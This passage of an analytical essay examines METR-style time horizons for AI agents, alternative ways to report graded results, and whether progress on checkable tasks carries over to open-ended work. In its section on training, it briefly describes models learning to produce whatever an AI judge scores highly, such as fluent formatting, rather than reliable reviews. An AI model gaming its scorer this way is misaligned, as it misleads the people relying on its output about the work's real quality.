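5. **Does the same increase in human time mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?** Going from one hour to two may let a writer finish the essay. Going from 20 hours to 40 may let the same writer read another book. Nobody has shown that these make an essay harder for AI by the same amount.

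Nguyen and Fithian note that tasks can still have useful difficulty scores when human time doesn't predict them, so a weak relationship with time doesn't necessarily rule out measurement. The quality target for essays creates a more basic problem, because the meaning of a completion time changes from one essay to the next, and better timing can't fix that.

### Other ways to report the results

The simplest improvement is to publish a separate success curve for each pass mark, as Mertens and colleagues do. Readers who need only a usable draft can look at the top curve, and those who want something better than a colleague would write can look at the bottom one. The horizon is 100 hours at one pass mark and 0.2 seconds at another, and a single curve labeled "success" would hide that difference.

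**Ordinal models** use the whole scale at once. Ordinal means that the scores have an order but not necessarily equal gaps. The average MIT score was 6.9, but that number is hard to interpret, since going from 6 to 7 means that nobody has to edit the answer, while going from 7 to 8 means something else. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns against averaging such scores for this reason. The graded response model, which *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies to AI judges, assumes instead that each answer has an underlying quality and that each score has a threshold:

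log-odds of score k or higher = α · (quality − threshold for k)

The number α measures how sharply the judge separates answers just above a threshold from those just below it. Researchers could model the MIT data by assuming that quality falls with the logarithm of human time and that the slope is the same for every score. The three fitted slopes, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.21, are close enough to make a shared slope a reasonable starting assumption. METR's results also support sharing a slope, since one slope for all AI models predicted unseen results better than separate slopes did.

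The separate MIT curves already show what the output would look like:

| Score | One-hour tasks | Ten-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superior (9) | 29% | 25% |
| Average worker (8) | 24% | 21% |
| Minimally sufficient (7) | 10% | 11% |
| Needs edits or worse (1–6) | 37% | 43% |

Scores on a scale can also carry more information than passes and failures. According to *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a rating with nine well-separated levels can in theory be worth up to eight pass-or-fail judgments of the same sharpness, so researchers might need fewer ratings. The paper hasn't tested this on graded ratings, and the advantage won't hold if raters can't tell the levels apart. An ordinal model doesn't fix the problem with the time horizon either. With a shared slope of 0.25, the gap of about one log-odds between average and superior answers would still separate their horizons by a factor of 10,000.

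**Success rates at fixed durations** avoid that problem. Nguyen and Fithian plot each AI's predicted success at seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The lines visibly bunch together where human time is a weak guide to difficulty, as it is between four and 15 minutes. In that range, a horizon would turn a small improvement in success into a large jump. For reports and designs, a researcher could publish success rates on tasks of about one hour, ten hours and 40 hours, along with the pass mark and the judge. These figures can be reported even when success doesn't fall with task length.

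Forecasts in this form are also easier to check than a predicted horizon of several centuries. Mertens and colleagues project that if progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025, by 2030 the best models will give minimally sufficient answers to most of the survey's tasks 88 to 97% of the time, and superior ones 78 to 91% of the time. They consider this an upper bound. Anyone could test the projection by rerunning the survey in 2030.

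**Ability scores** don't use completion times. Nguyen and Fithian's model scores each AI based on which tasks it solves and how difficult those tasks are for other AI systems. After rescaling, these scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. METR's graph may therefore track general ability on its tasks more closely than it tracks a length of time. Such scores would also work for essays if the judges broadly agreed about quality, and nobody would have to decide how long an essay takes.

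The drawback is that an ability score of 1.3 is hard to interpret for someone deciding whether to hire a writer. Researchers could make the scale easier to interpret by including essays that people wrote under set time limits, as they would to estimate human-equivalent time. An AI's score might then fall between those of the four-hour and 16-hour essays. The result would still be in hours, but it would be based on human writing that the judges had read rather than on the point where a nearly flat line crosses 50%.

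## Does progress on tasks with endpoints carry over to open-ended work?

People often use METR's graph to predict far more than software engineering. Posts about it often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes. Many of those workers write reports, produce designs or analyze problems, so the prediction assumes that progress on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. The argument has four premises:

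1. Time horizons on tasks that a computer can check are growing exponentially.
2. The same scale of human working time fits open-ended work.
3. The ability that raises success on checkable tasks also raises success on open-ended ones.
4. An AI system with a horizon of T can replace T of human work, at a quality people accept.

### Exponential growth on checkable tasks

Time horizons have exceeded even forecasts that allowed for some acceleration. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By November, the best models could reportedly do tasks that take a person a working week.

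The weak point is the measurement of long tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could change Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. Better measurements are expensive, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour and one attempt at a 160-hour task would therefore cost at least $8,000. Lee also expects that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. These problems affect the horizons more than their growth rate, which barely changed when ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human completion times.

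*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same increase in capability, the way one degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature. Exponential growth in a measure therefore needn't mean exponential growth in capability. For example, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows exponentially in hours. But under METR's formula, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the log-odds of success on tasks of any fixed length rise linearly, by 2.0 a year.

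The premise still holds as a claim about hours. But the log-odds of success are more useful for open-ended work, because they don't require a completion time. If they rise by 2.0 in a year, an agent's success rate on a type of task will rise from 50% to 88% over that year.

### One scale for both kinds of work

Human completion time predicts AI agents' success well on software tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests this is because agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. Writing a long report also takes many actions, so human completion time might predict success there too.

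One objection is that the time a report takes depends on how good it has to be. Another is that, even when researchers have measured the time well, a system's time horizon on one kind of task may not carry over to other kinds. A 2025 Epoch AI essay cites a calculation by the economist Tamay Besiroglu, who applied the idea of a time horizon to chess. Computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, although they couldn't do a day's work at almost anything else. The link the calculation assumes between chess ratings and time is speculative, but more recent systems are uneven too. In a January note, METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software.

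A defender of the argument can reply that the horizons can differ and still grow at similar rates. Researchers could test this by fixing a judge and a pass mark and measuring a separate horizon for reports. Similar growth is more plausible now than it was for chess, because the same model now writes both code and reports, while a chess program could only play chess. But measuring a horizon requires success to fall clearly as tasks get longer, and it hardly did when workers rated short AI answers in the MIT study. For work like that, it is better to ask whether success rates on the two kinds of task rise together.

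### Long projects that are easy to divide

Horizons can be ambiguous even for software. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has discussed very long software tasks whose results are easy to check, on which AI agents seem to have horizons of months or more. One reply is that such tasks need a more careful definition of the horizon, based on an unlimited supply of people who can each work on the project for only T hours before someone else takes over. The agents' horizon is the T at which these people could do what the agents can do. On that definition, it might be only a few days or a week.

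Greenblatt thought this reasonably likely, but wanted to cap the relay's total labor at about 100 times what the task would normally need. Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of progress and each newcomer spends ten hours catching up. With 40-hour turns, the relay needs 34 people and 1,340 hours. With 12-hour turns, each person makes only two hours of progress, so it needs 500 people and 6,000 hours. With ten-hour turns, the project never finishes because each person spends the whole turn catching up. AI agents can catch up much faster than people if their predecessors leave clear notes, so they may be able to do long projects with fairly short turns.

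Some open-ended work also divides well. For example, several people can search different databases for a literature review. But a writer can't run a test to see whether the first half of a report has set up a convincing argument, as a programmer who takes over part of a large program can to see whether the previous part works. An agent that can finish a months-long software project by dividing it up and testing each part may therefore still struggle with a report that takes a person two weeks.

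### METR's tests of judgment

In September 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026). METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, also included tasks that require judgment. It focuses on abilities relevant to automating AI research.

In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the staff considered none of them useful. But it also reports that METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar," compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

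These statements are compatible if the bar is lower than the standard for using an evaluation. Models may have moved up a grade or two without reaching the top one, in which case the designs would have improved considerably while the share of useful ones stayed at zero.

The number of designs METR scored also matters, but the press accounts don't give it. If METR scored ten, an AI system whose designs were useful 25% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of producing no useful ones. If it scored 50 and none were useful, a true rate above 6% would be unlikely. Faisal notes that METR has only a few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

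In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Disagreement among philosophers can't alone explain the gap, because people were held to the same standard. A model that can't recognize a good argument is also a poor judge to use when training another model to write one.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told *MIT Technology Review* that the move toward more creative evaluations was welcome. Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

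Progress does seem to carry over to open-ended work, but at very different rates for different kinds of work. METR's tasks are evidence that judgment lags behind coding. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the best published success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. That is an increase of 3.3 in log-odds, faster than the 2.0 a year that METR's trend implies for software. Many of the early failures were basic faults such as missing files, which may be easier to fix than poor judgment. In the MIT survey, the log-odds rose by only about 0.4 a year.

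### Why training might favor checkable work

The usual explanation for the gap is that AI companies can train models directly on tasks that a computer can score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. For a bug fix, the score can come from automated tests that run in seconds.

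Scoring a report takes much longer. Experts in GDPval spent more than an hour on each comparison. For some decisions, such as which research direction to pursue, it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

Companies can use an AI judge instead, but the model then learns to produce what that judge scores highly. The judges in *LitReview Arena* seemed to reward fluency and formatting, and training on scores like theirs could make literature reviews smoother without making them more reliable.

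Epoch AI found some evidence for the training explanation when it examined whether AI progress had sped up. The three measures that accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have focused on improving their models. Progress on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, didn't accelerate in the same way. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on WeirdML's setup, in which models have no external tools. It cautions that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

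A computer can score WeirdML too, so if Epoch AI's suggestion is right, checkable answers aren't enough, and companies also have to train on similar work. Checkable answers may not be necessary either, since companies can improve some open-ended work without an automatic test. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, experts came to prefer AI prose after researchers trained models further on high-quality books. Reinforcement learning can explain why coding improved first, but judgment won't necessarily stay behind.

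### From a horizon to replacing people

OpenAI has tried to measure how much of its own research AI can do. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

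A follow-up on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), looked at where agents' performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. *MIT Technology Review* noted that people disagree about how to interpret this gap.

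Open-endedness can't be the whole explanation, because engineers can test inference code much more easily than a market report. Missing context may also matter. In an example from Epoch AI's essay, an AI system can write a fluent email reply to a job offer but may have no information about whether the recipient wants the job or what they and the sender discussed last week. An agent at OpenAI may similarly lack the reasons for an old design decision. Most reports also depend on such context.

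Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Google's internal horizon is about nine minutes. OpenAI's is about 12 minutes based on Naam's ratios, or 16 minutes according to Faisal's adjusted figure.

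The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. A success curve that passes through 80% at 12 to 16 minutes and 46% at about three hours crosses 50% at a little over two hours. If METR's working week is a 50% horizon, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Success rate | METR's tasks | OpenAI's internal tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | a little over 2 hours | nearly 20 |
| 80% | 7 to 10 hours | 12 to 16 minutes | 25 to 50 |

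The 80% figure for METR's tasks is based on the assumption that the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was in 2025. Comparing the figures also means assuming that the agents are similar. Naam also gives a much larger ratio, 133, based on an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI systems in September. That would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, well above the working week reported in November, so the smaller ratio is more believable.

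Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone to complete, an objection that Naam discusses. If 10% of assignments are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, but employers can't remove them from ordinary work so easily.

An agent doesn't have to replace a person to save time. Suppose it succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks, and an employee spends 20 minutes checking each result and redoes the failures from scratch. The employee then spends just under two hours per task on average, saving about a third of the time. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to about three hours and 40 minutes, which is longer than doing the work without AI. An agent with the same time horizon can therefore save time on code with good tests but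 not on a report whose every claim needs checking. This makes the replacement premise the weakest of the four.

### Why open-ended work might be easier

Open-ended work can also be more forgiving than software. Suppose a program and a report each have 100 parts, and an AI system gets each part right 99% of the time. If a single mistake breaks the program, it works 37% of the time, but if a client accepts up to two small mistakes in the report, it passes 92% of the time. A client may also accept many different reports, while a program usually has to work with one existing set of files.

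The difference shrinks when agents can run tests and repair their code. Mistakes in a report are harder to find, and a single wrong assumption about market size can make a 40-page analysis useless. Still, many everyday requests have a low standard for acceptable work, and the MIT survey suggests that AI already meets it fairly often.

The past year's progress on METR's evaluation-design task suggests that the judgment gap could also close quickly. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 already chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts. But those experiments led to a measurable score, so TasteVal is better evidence about judgment in research with clear results than in essays.

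### Predictions for the next year

If the best horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 400 hours, or nearly two and a half working months, in November 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. That slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when growth was still at least as fast as the rate the post described.

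Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects progress to speed up further. Mowshowitz cites METR's 5 November report on AI research at Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Using a simple extrapolation, Mowshowitz concludes that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of better ones, could be less than a year away. Naam objects that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence, which makes the estimate hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

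Naam expects real work to keep lagging, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Lee also expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones people care about, since the goals of long projects often change and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

OpenAI could test these views by repeating its measurements in November 2027. If its internal horizon grows tenfold, as METR's trend would suggest, its agents should succeed at 80% of tasks lasting two hours or more, and at 75% to 80% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 46% now. If Naam is right, both success rates will be much lower, even if agents can complete benchmark tasks that take people two months by then.

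To test judgment, METR could repeat the evaluation-design task with the same standard and enough attempts to estimate a success rate. If ability carries over quickly, its staff should find at least some of the designs worth using. If the training explanation is right and companies don't find a better way to score such work, the designs should improve much more slowly than performance on checkable tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so a year may not be long enough to tell.
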